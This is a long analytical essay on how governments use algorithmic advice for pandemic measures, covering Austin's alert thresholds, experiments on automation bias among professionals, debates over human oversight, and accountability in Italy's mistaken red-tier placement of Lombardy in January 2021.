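Austin, Texas, used optimised thresholds, and people remained free to depart from them. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of the Austin area that was used to search for the hospital-admission levels at which the city should tighten or relax its measures. The search set the numbers in a simple rule that people had already designed, whereas a recommender learns the decision rule itself.

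The researchers searched for the rule that kept COVID-19 patients within the area's 331 intensive-care beds in 95% of simulated epidemics at the lowest total cost. They assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the one below it. The resulting rule moved to red, the strictest stage, when admissions averaged more than 120 a day over a week. In the simulator, it led to a median of 14 days in red and a 2.7% chance of running out of beds, compared with 39 days and 38% for thresholds based on France's system. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because the researchers tuned their own thresholds in the simulator they used for the comparison.

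Within weeks, in October 2020, the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers reran the optimisation and found that the strict stages should start earlier. According to Yang and colleagues, the city feared that announcing the change immediately would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions were rising. The delay may have been good politics, but it temporarily removed one of the main benefits of publishing a threshold, because residents were following one that was out of date.

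By December the threshold for Stage 5, the city's top stage, was 50 admissions a day. The average reached 50.1 on 21 December, and the city declared Stage 5 two days later. CultureMap Austin's *Austin enters final Stage 5 in risk-based coronavirus guidelines* reports that officials had said only that they "would consider" moving at that point. They also looked at other figures, such as ventilator use. Mayor Steve Adler told KVUE that the new orders were mostly recommendations and had no "mandated rules".

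In Austin, the optimised thresholds were advisory, but a much cruder state rule was legally binding. Under the governor's order, businesses in a region had to cut their occupancy from 75% to 50% once COVID-19 patients had filled more than 15% of hospital capacity for seven days. *Texas state-by-state COVID-19 guidance*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, dates this change in the Austin area to 11 January 2021.

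The number of intensive-care patients peaked on 12 January, just below 200. Yang and colleagues, who include Austin's mayor, credit the move to the top stage with preventing an overwhelming surge. The state's occupancy limit cannot have stopped the rise, because it had been in force for only a day and people take longer than that to become critically ill. The city's advice may have helped, but residents who saw hospitals filling up may have become more careful without it. By March 2021 Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. This is encouraging, but other differences between Austin and the rest of the state, rather than the alerts, could explain the gap.

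### Whether a trigger should bind

The best argument for binding triggers is speed. A government that has to debate each closure may easily lose a week while cases are growing fast. Ministers are tempted to wait because they take the blame at once for the harm a closure does, while the infections it prevents are invisible. A trigger removes that temptation by settling the decision in advance. It also lets schools and businesses prepare, and it means that districts with the same figures are treated alike, which the German states had failed to do.

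However, a trigger prevents hesitation but does not make up for missing data. Britain was testing so little in March 2020 that a trigger based on case numbers would also have been late, and ministers might have been reassured that it had not been reached.

Better testing can cause the opposite error. Suppose a German district has 180 infections per 100,000 people in a week and finds half of them. Its official rate is 90, and the brake stays off. If it then tests more widely and finds 60%, the rate rises to 108 and a curfew follows, although the epidemic has not grown. Mistakes in the records can also trigger restrictions wrongly, as in January 2021, when faulty data put Lombardy in Italy's strictest regional tier.

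The risk that a threshold represents also changes over time. A given infection rate is less dangerous after the most vulnerable people have been vaccinated, and Austin's rule went out of date when the hospitals lost 131 beds. Austin's researchers were checking their assumptions every week and caught the problem. If the rule had been fixed in statute, changing it would have required time and someone with the power to amend it.

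The last objection is that nobody decides the measure is right on the day it takes effect. This is only partly true of the German brake. Parliament debated a specific number, a list of restrictions and an end date about ten weeks away, so its members knew roughly what they were choosing. Legislators who tied a curfew to a learned decision rule would know much less about what they were approving, because the rule could respond to a new situation in a way nobody had foreseen.

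Binding triggers are therefore defensible for short measures that depend on one reliable, published figure, if someone can suspend them when the figure is wrong. They are much harder to defend for learned rules tested only in simulation. A trigger can still be useful there if crossing the threshold requires a decision rather than an automatic closure. Greece's 0.5% threshold worked roughly this way, because crossing it opened a discussion. A government could also require the responsible minister to adopt or reject the measure within two days and publish the reasons. This would be slower than the German brake, but any delay would be visible.

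### A governor who always agrees

The five roles can be harder to separate in practice than on paper. Suppose a recommender sends a state governor one proposal a week, and after six months she has accepted all 26, though she was free to reject any of them. Formally, the system only makes recommendations, and each order has legal force because she signed it, but it is less clear whether she is still deciding anything.

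The governor's record of accepting 26 proposals in a row doesn't show on its own whether she was still reading them. We would expect the same record from a careful governor with a good tool. Even if she studied every proposal carefully and tended to disagree with one in twenty, she would have about a 26% chance of accepting 26 in a row. That chance would be higher if most of the proposals were to leave policy unchanged.

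A more informative test is what would have happened if she had done nothing one week. If no order would have gone out, her signature still matters. If her staff would have sent the order anyway, or if agencies had already begun closing schools because of the proposal, the system has become a default without anyone choosing to make it one. And if she cannot describe any proposal that she would have refused, the system is working much like a trigger, except that no legislature approved the rule and it has no expiry date.

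The German judges' point about time suggests that the governor's position weakens as the months pass. They were ruling on a legislature, not on a governor using a software tool, but their reasoning carries over well. In the first week she has little except the tool's projections, and relying on them may be the best she can do. By week 26 she could have compared half a year of projections with what happened, and asked her own epidemiologists to prepare an alternative before they saw the tool's proposal. If she has done both and still agrees every time, she is making the decisions, but if she has done neither, the recommendations became decisions at some point during those six months, though probably nobody could identify when.

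## How officials use algorithmic advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so nobody can detect either from an official's acceptance rate alone. For example, a governor who accepts 26 proposals in a row has made no mistake if all 26 were good.

Over-reliance also includes failing to act because a tool raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls this an error of omission, and acting on bad advice an error of commission. Omissions could be especially harmful in an epidemic, because a recommender that fails to recognise a new disease may propose nothing in the weeks when a closure would do most good. Under-reliance can also kill, and the paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system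 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Officials can misuse algorithmic advice for different reasons. Suppose a minister closes schools on a tool's advice even though her epidemiologists have shown her that a laboratory counted the same tests twice. This is automation bias, because she followed the advice despite evidence against it. A second minister, who has always opposed closures, shows selective adherence when he accepts the tool's proposals to keep schools open but asks for a second opinion whenever it proposes closing them. A third minister has 20 minutes before a press conference and no other information, so she approves the tool's recommendation. She is deferring under time pressure and may not have ignored any evidence. Another day would probably help her, but the second minister might use it to look for reasons to keep schools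 open.

### Dutch experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

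The 1,345 civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but their evidence of selective adherence still comes only from members of the public.

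Better evidence about officials comes from the police. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. Officers who behave like this will reject some bad advice, but the paper points out that a fair system is unlikely to correct their biases. Similarly, a health minister who believes that the public will not tolerate another closure may be convinced by a proposal to wait but want more study before accepting a proposal to act.

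### Professionals who received wrong advice

The experiment closest to government work with language models tested caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food assistance. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about the eligibility rules. Some received no help, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so that the share of correct ones ranged from 53% to 100%.

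Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with the best chatbots answered 76%. But on questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion available, seeing it lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38% without help. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' ratings of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They also relied too little on good chatbots, answering only 65% of hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

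Doctors have taken part in stricter tests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on each by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, so extreme haste does not explain the result.

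An earlier study of 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed them 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Officials could come to trust a policy recommender too much in the same way, if it gives sensible advice for several quiet weeks before a new variant makes its advice wrong.

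None of these three studies compared a machine's wrong advice with the same advice from a colleague, so they show that advice can mislead professionals, but not that people trust machines more than they trust other people. Kahn and colleagues made that comparison with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst.

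The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They were also more influenced by how well tested the adviser was said to be, switching in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. However, the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the description did not help the cadets spot errors. The cadets had also done better in practice rounds (77% correct, against 52% for the public), which gave them less reason to change their answers.

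### From clinics to cabinet rooms

No published experiment appears to have tested how real officials choose pandemic measures when given a recommender's advice, so any estimate of how ministers would behave has to rely on studies of people doing other jobs.

The effects measured in trials are unlikely to be the same size in pandemic policymaking. In some trials, researchers made half or nearly a third of the advice wrong, and a real recommender might be wrong more or less often. Participants worked alone on questions with known answers, whereas a minister has advisers and chooses between measures that nobody can mark as right or wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

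Some of these differences would make officials more careful than doctors, and others would make them less careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, which matters for people who face elections. It also cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and an epidemic brings both. Elected officials often have no training in public health, and even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion they received was incorrect. The finding most likely to apply to officials is that people are poor at telling good advice from bad when they cannot easily check it, though nobody knows how often ministers would make this mistake.

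### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments respond to these risks by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. As a result, Green argued, a government can answer objections to a faulty tool by promising human review, which makes the tool look legitimate without making it safer.

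Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy requires. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the tool. He does not conclude that algorithms should act alone. EpiWorld, the system by Memon and colleagues, passes its unsafe proposals to a human but lacks the evidence Green asks for. Nobody has tested whether that person would recognise a bad proposal.

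Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a reviewer at the end of the process comes in too late, because designers have already set the objective and the trade-offs. An official could notice that a proposed closure is based on faulty case counts and still not know that the objective gave no weight to schooling. Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, still require human oversight but say it counts only if people have a real capacity to question, override and interrupt the system, which someone approving recommendations under time pressure lacks.

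People sometimes do catch an algorithm's errors, which is one reply to Green. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child-welfare hotline where staff saw a computed risk score for each call. Staff were less likely to follow the scores that were wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence because it comes from real work. But the staff also had information from the call itself, and a governor may have no equivalent source to check a projection of next month's admissions against.

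Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Greek officials reviewed Eva's candidates for travel restrictions partly because travel rules are diplomatically sensitive, and they could judge that without producing better estimates than Eva's. This is a good reason for officials to keep the decision, but it doesn't address the first flaw Green identifies, because an official can weigh diplomacy well and still miss a faulty estimate.

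A more radical objection is that human overrides are dangerous, because rejecting the advice of a better-performing tool leads to deaths. Several medical studies support the premise that a tool can outperform doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 doctors. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

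In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered 16 dermatology questions each, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the system was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying every answer. Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. The doctors kept a wrong answer or switched to another wrong one in 61 cases where the system was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where it was wrong.

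Whether oversight helps depends on the quality of the tool. Suppose the tool is right in a share $p$ of decisions, and an official rejects a share $d$ of its wrong proposals and a share $f$ of its right ones. If she always finds the right measure after rejecting a wrong proposal, which is generous, then

$$\text{share of right decisions}=p(1-f)+(1-p)\,d$$

If the official accepted every proposal, she would be right with probability $p$, the tool's accuracy. Her review improves on this only if $(1-p)\,d > pf$, where $d$ is the share of the tool's errors she catches and $f$ is the share of its good proposals she rejects. If the tool is right 90% of the time and she catches half its errors, she must reject fewer than about 6% of its good proposals. If it is right 60% of the time and she still catches half its errors, she can reject almost a third.

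This is a serious argument for deferring to a tool with a long record of good results in the same task. It is much weaker for a pandemic recommender because nobody knows $p$. A high score in a simulator does not establish it, since the official's review is meant to catch the errors that the simulator shares with the tool. The formula also gives every error equal weight, although one needless national closure could do more harm than several small delays. Present evidence supports both Green's warning against assuming that reviewers will catch errors and his opponents' warning against assuming that overrides are harmless. A government therefore has to measure how often its reviewers catch errors and how much harm their overrides do, which is unusually difficult in an epidemic.

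### Why officials rarely learn whether the advice was right

A radiologist can often find out from a biopsy whether a suspicious mammogram showed cancer, but a minister who closes schools may wait two weeks or more before hospital figures show any effect, and by then she has made other decisions that affect the same figures.

Even after the admissions figures arrive, an official cannot see what would have happened without the closure. If admissions fall, the tool's supporters will credit the closure, and if admissions rise, they can say the rise would have been worse without it. Officials can interpret either result as support for the trust or distrust they already had in the tool.

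An official gets few chances to learn how reliable a tool is. Even if she could tell for certain whether each decision was right, which is unrealistic, the first ten major decisions could easily lead her to trust a worse tool and abandon a better one. A tool that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of being right in at least nine of the ten, while one that is right 90% of the time has about a 26% chance of getting at least two wrong.

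Researchers can sometimes use a field trial to compare decisions made with and without algorithmic advice. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in child protection in which researchers randomly chose, for each household, whether social workers saw its risk scores. A health agency could run a similar trial for small, frequent choices, such as where to send mobile testing teams. A national government makes too few decisions about closing schools for such a trial.

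*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. This can get worse over time if the people able to check the output lose practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the fall.

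Evidence on skill loss in government still consists mostly of people's fears. In a European Commission study based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, public servants who valued generative AI also worried about over-reliance and losing skills. Epidemic modellers have a particular problem because years can pass between pandemics. If a recommender prepares every projection in the meantime, an agency may have nobody who can produce an independent one when a new virus arrives.

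### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking officials to write down their own judgement before they see the tool's proposal takes little effort, and the record shows afterwards whether the advice changed their minds. It does not reliably protect them from bad advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system contradicted it with a wrong one. No group saw the advice first, so the study cannot show whether answering beforehand made this less likely. An official with no training in epidemiology would in any case have to get the first judgement from her advisers.

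Explanations and citations may help officials, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word, but citations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. When the system in Chanda and colleagues' study was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When the system was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The doctors rated the citations themselves, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have judged its sources generously. Even so, officials should not take a fluent explanation or a list of references as a sign that someone has checked the advice.

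The evidence for displaying uncertainty is better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), although the trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure or the ratings helped.

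The traffic light showed the average rating of three language models from different families, so the study also tested using several models to check one another. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and the checking models were not particularly likely to share them. If several epidemic models shared a mistake about a new disease, the light would stay green. An uncertainty display can also be misleadingly precise, as EpiWorld's forecast ranges were.

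Showing officials several competing models may reduce automation bias but make selective adherence easier. If one model recommends closing schools and another recommends waiting, a minister can choose the recommendation he already prefers. Advisers could limit this by agreeing how to combine the models before anyone sees the results, and by explaining which assumption causes the results to differ.

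Training alone has a poor record, though researchers have not tested it fairly. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the training. The West Point cadets also receive instruction in AI, but they differed from the public in too many other ways to credit that instruction for their results.

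Practice with planted errors seems more promising than lectures because it gives officials feedback that a real epidemic does not. In an exercise, organisers could feed the recommender a duplicated batch of test results, or a disease that spreads twice as fast as the ones it was trained on, and tell officials the same afternoon which proposals they should have refused. Organisers would also need to include good proposals and count how many the officials rejected, or the exercise would reward refusing everything. The published trials used planted errors to measure over-reliance, not to train people out of it, so it is unknown whether the skill would last until the next pandemic. Planting errors in live advice would be reckless, since an official might act on one.

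The same exercises could protect against the loss of skill if the agency's epidemiologists ran some of them without the recommender, estimating R from incomplete data, projecting admissions and proposing a measure themselves. If an exercise shows that they can no longer do this, the agency still has time to retrain them.

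## Who is accountable for a recommended measure

Even officials who have practised with a recommender will sometimes close schools on bad advice or keep them open against good advice. Parents who lose wages and families who lose a relative will then want somebody to answer for the decision. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

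The actor can be a person, such as a minister, or an organisation, such as a health agency. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation or bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information, but the forum does not have to impose them.

Much of what people call accountability falls outside Bovens's definition. An agency that publishes its recommender's code is being transparent, which helps a forum but doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. A citizens' panel that helps choose the weights in the objective takes part before the decision, whereas accountability in this sense comes afterwards.

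People use "responsible" in several other senses. Suppose a clerk in a regional health office leaves a field blank in thousands of records, the national estimate of R comes out too high, and the health minister closes the region's shops. The clerk is causally responsible, because the shops would otherwise have stayed open, and so are the statisticians who decided how to treat blank fields and the minister who signed the order. Moral blame depends on what each of them knew and could have done, and the clerk may deserve none if nobody had explained what the field was for. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and a ministry can be liable even when no individual was careless. The minister can also be held politically responsible and lose her job over a mistake made by people she has never met.

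Accountability starts with a duty to explain. A forum often has to demand an explanation from someone who turns out to be blameless, because it cannot tell who deserves blame until it has heard what happened.

### Information, explanation and consequences

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) applies Bovens's definition to algorithms that advise public officials, and treats accountability as a process with three stages: information, explanation and consequences. In her view, the actors are still the people who build a system and the people in public bodies who buy and use it.

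At the information stage, a forum needs to know what the system did. But a neural network can combine thousands of internal features that even its engineers cannot interpret, and a supplier may keep even a simple model secret. Busuioc's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The company did not disclose its method, so the journalists who accused COMPAS of racial bias had to compare its scores with who reoffended. Reporters could not easily do the same for a tool that recommends school closures, because nobody observes what would have happened under the alternative.

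The explanation stage requires reasons as well as data. Developers sometimes explain an opaque model by training a simpler one to imitate it. But the simpler model may rely on different variables, so a minister could sincerely give parliament reasons for a closure that have little to do with why the system proposed it. She would also have to explain how much the proposal influenced her own decision, which she could not do just by saying that the model recommended the closure.

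Busuioc prefers that public bodies use models people can read directly. She cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did with 137. Epidemics may be harder to model with so few variables.

Problems at the first two stages carry over to the third. If a parliamentary committee cannot tell whether a harmful closure resulted from bad data, a poor simulator or the minister's judgement, it cannot fairly penalise anyone, and the data office, the supplier and the minister can each blame the others.

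### Lombardy's week in the red tier

Italy had an unusually public argument of this kind in January 2021, over a system that used fixed indicators and no machine learning. The case is therefore an easier test of Bovens's definition than a recommender would be.

From 6 November 2020, Italy placed each region in a yellow, orange or red tier. In the red tier, all non-essential shops had to close, people had to stay at home except for work, health and similar reasons, and older pupils had lessons online (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities*). In the orange tier, most shops could open. A control room at the health ministry reviewed 21 indicators for each region every week, and the minister then signed an order.

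The tier depended on an overall risk rating and on which of four scenarios matched the region's R. Paroni, D'Apice and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Traffic Light Approach* that, under the rules of late 2020, a region in either of the two mildest scenarios went into yellow whatever its risk rating. R, one of the 21 indicators, could therefore decide the tier. Riccardo, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021), some of whom designed the risk rating, object in *COVID-19 response* that the rating gave R very little weight. This is true, but R also affected the tier directly through the scenarios.

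In mid-January the national institute of health, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), estimated Lombardy's R at 1.4, and the ministry drafted an order to put the region in the red tier. Regione Lombardia (2021) objected that the estimate was for 30 December and that weekly cases had since fallen by 1.8%. It also objected that Lombardy had 133 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, compared with 366 in Veneto, which was not going into the red tier. But the region accepted the estimate itself, calling the increase in R consistent with the rise in weekly cases of about a quarter at the end of December, from 10,920 to 13,721. Lombardy entered the red tier on 17 January.

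The estimate was wrong. The institute calculated R from the number of people who developed symptoms on each date. Accademia dei Lincei's *L'indice Rt e quel che la Campania non dice* explains that epidemiologists prefer this method because it does not depend on how many people get tested. However, it does depend on regions recording when symptoms began. ISS's *Lombardy* (2021), a press release, describes how Lombardy's records led to the error:

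1. Each record had one field for the date when symptoms began and another for clinical status, meaning how severe the symptoms were. Lombardy sent many records with a date but no status.
2. The institute at first counted these people as symptomatic, because a date suggests that there were symptoms.
3. If a patient recovered or died and the status was still blank, the institute reclassified the case as asymptomatic and removed it from the calculation.
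4. Lombardy then marked many of these patients as recovered. Their cases dropped out of the earlier weeks, while similar cases stayed in the most recent week.
5. Symptomatic cases therefore seemed to be growing quickly, and the estimate of R rose.

For example, suppose the epidemic is steady and 1,000 people are recorded with a symptom date every week, 400 of them with no clinical status. Once the earlier week's 400 have recovered, the institute counts 600 cases for that week and 1,000 for the latest one, so cases appear to have risen by two-thirds.

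Blitz Quotidiano's *Lombardia rossa per errore, in uno scambio di mail la prova*, which retells a report in La Repubblica, gives the real figures. The correction reduced the count of people whose symptoms had begun between 15 and 30 December from 14,180 to 4,918. It also lowered the estimate of R from 1.4 to 0.88, which meant the epidemic had been shrinking. The institute's original estimate had looked precise, with a range of 1.38 to 1.43, because such a range allows for chance but not for faulty records.

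Blitz Quotidiano gives a different cause, that people who had recovered stayed in the count of infections. The institute's account is more detailed and explains why only recent estimates for Lombardy were too high, but it came from one of the two parties to the dispute.

### "Silence means assent"

Italy had a procedure for catching such errors. Regions sent their data every Wednesday, and the institute returned a first calculation for them to check before the control room met on Friday. According to the institute, the rule was "silence means assent", and Lombardy had never questioned an estimate of R.

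This is a weak check, because a region may stay silent whether it has examined the figures or never opened the e-mail. Lombardy's letter about the draft order shows that even an active reader could miss the error. Diagnosed cases had risen in late December, which made a high R plausible, and nobody could have detected the blank fields from the result alone.

The system's designers had anticipated a similar problem. One of the 21 indicators measured how many symptomatic cases had a recorded date of onset, and too many missing dates in a region triggered an alert. Lombardy's faulty records had the date but lacked the status, so this indicator would not have revealed them.

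But the institute had noticed the blank fields and told the region about them several times. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the institute asked Lombardy on 7 January to recheck its data, and that the region did not reply until 19 January, when it asked for a new calculation. Lombardy sent corrected data on 20 January. VareseNews' *Il documento dell’ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l’errore sulla zona rossa* (2021) summarises the technical report that followed, in which Lombardy's risk rating was still high but its R now matched the mildest scenario. The minister annulled the order on 23 January.

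Lombardy then moved to orange, although its corrected figures fitted the yellow tier. SaronnoNews' *Attesa la nuova classificazione delle regioni ma la Lombardia potrebbe rimanere arancione* (2021) explains that orange had been the correct tier the week before and that a region had to stay in a tier for at least 14 days.

The region's president, Attilio Fontana, said in LegnanoNews' *Covid, Fontana* (2021) that Lombardy had left the red tier because it had challenged the government's figures. In VareseNews' *Fontana* (2021), he blamed a malfunction in the algorithm that calculated R. The institute replied that the algorithm was correct, the same for every region, and unchanged since April.

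The institute has the better case, because the region sent incomplete records after repeated warnings and the region's own corrections brought R down. But the defence that "the algorithm is correct" doesn't cover how the institute handled the blank records or reported its estimate. The institute chose to count cases with a blank status at first and remove them later. If it had always counted them or always left them out, the blanks would have had much less effect on the apparent growth. It also knew about the anomaly and still published an estimate with a very narrow range.

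Lombardy's centre-left mayors argued that somebody would have noticed the error much sooner if the region had published its data (Bassani, 2021, *Dopo l’errore sulla zona rossa i sindaci chiedono alla Regione trasparenza*). They may well have been right, although they were the regional government's political opponents. A weekly count of blank fields would have been enough to reveal the error without identifying any patient.

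### What followed from the explanations

The region had also sued over the tier rules on 19 January, the same day it asked the institute for a new calculation. The judge adjourned the case two days later to obtain epidemiological data, according to VareseNews' *Zona Rossa, rinviata a lunedì la decisione del Tar sul ricorso lombardo* (2021). The minister then annulled the order. Natoli (2021), in *I danni da illegittima misura di contenimento della pandemia*, argues that this left nothing to challenge, although businesses could still claim damages. Fontana said the region would continue its suit.

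The outcome of the suit is unclear. Riccardo and colleagues wrote in November 2021 that interest groups had started many legal actions over the risk assessments, and that none had led to a published rating being re-evaluated. The recalculation for Lombardy came from the region's own corrected data.

Retailers estimated that the week in red cost businesses across the region €600 million. They had an interest in a high figure, but the losses were clearly large, since the closures fell during the winter sales. They were still asking for compensation on 11 February, according to LegnanoNews' *Confcommercio Lombardia* (2021). Natoli considers the minister's order the direct legal cause of the losses, even though whoever supplied the wrong data would probably have to reimburse the state. The minister could therefore be the first to be held liable, despite having made no error in the calculation.

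The week in red may also have prevented some infections. Manica and colleagues estimate that in November 2020 R settled at 0.74 to 0.83 in red provinces and 0.80 to 0.93 in orange ones. A forum judging the order would have to consider both that possible benefit and the shops' losses.

By Bovens's definition, Italy did well at the first stage of accountability and poorly at the last. Within a week of the annulment, anyone could read which fields had been blank and how this had affected R. The region and the institute both explained what had happened, but mostly in press statements, where they could choose which questions to answer. The court was the forum best placed to question them, but the annulment removed the order at the centre of the case. The most visible consequence for either body was bad publicity. An algorithm's error can therefore be clearly explained without anyone judging the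 people involved or compensating those they harmed.

### If a learned system had proposed the tier

If Italy had instead trained a neural network to propose a tier from the same 21 indicators, the network would also have received the inflated R. A network trained on real, messy records might have learned to give R less weight when it conflicted with other figures, and might have proposed orange. One trained in a simulator with perfect records would have had no errors from which to learn this.

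With a neural network, finding the cause afterwards would have been harder. In the real case, investigators could trace the red tier to one number, correct it and look up the new tier. In a neural network, R would interact with 20 other indicators. Investigators could still rerun the network on the corrected records to see whether the bad data had changed the proposed tier, but only if the ministry had kept the data and the exact version of the network from that week, and if its contract with the supplier allowed outsiders to run it.

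But a rerun would not explain why the tier was justified. In 2021 the region could read the criteria, so it could object that the system gave too little weight to new cases per 100,000 people. The control room partly agreed. It had urged strict measures wherever that figure exceeded 250, regardless of R. If the system had been a neural network, the region would have had to guess how much each figure counted, and the minister might not have known either.

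Italy's published rules were also hard to follow, which makes the contrast smaller. Paroni and colleagues found the information scattered across several documents, with no statement of which indicators were used to answer some of the key questions in the risk assessment. The institute said it had explained the method for calculating R to every region in detail. Both can be true, since a region's statisticians can understand a method that is unclear to a shopkeeper.

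The system would probably have been easier to change if it had used a learned rule. Riccardo and colleagues complain that officials could not change an indicator without changing the law. A developer can retrain a network in days, which is useful when a new variant appears. But if nobody has to approve the new version, a region may object to a rule in January and find in February that a rule no official chose has replaced it.

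### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers see a deeper problem with learned systems than a difficult investigation. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a learning system stood between people and the outcome. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), mainly with machines in mind that keep learning after their makers have released them. Applied to a recommender, it goes like this:

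1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learned decision rule will propose in a new situation.
3. Therefore, when such a proposal leads to harm, nobody is responsible.

The first premise is plausible for moral blame, since it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither prevent nor expect, but it is not true of political responsibility or accountability. Ministers often have to answer for mistakes they neither made nor foresaw, because that duty comes with the office. A government can assign similar duties before it starts using a recommender, by naming who will answer for the recommender's data, simulator and objective, and for the final order.

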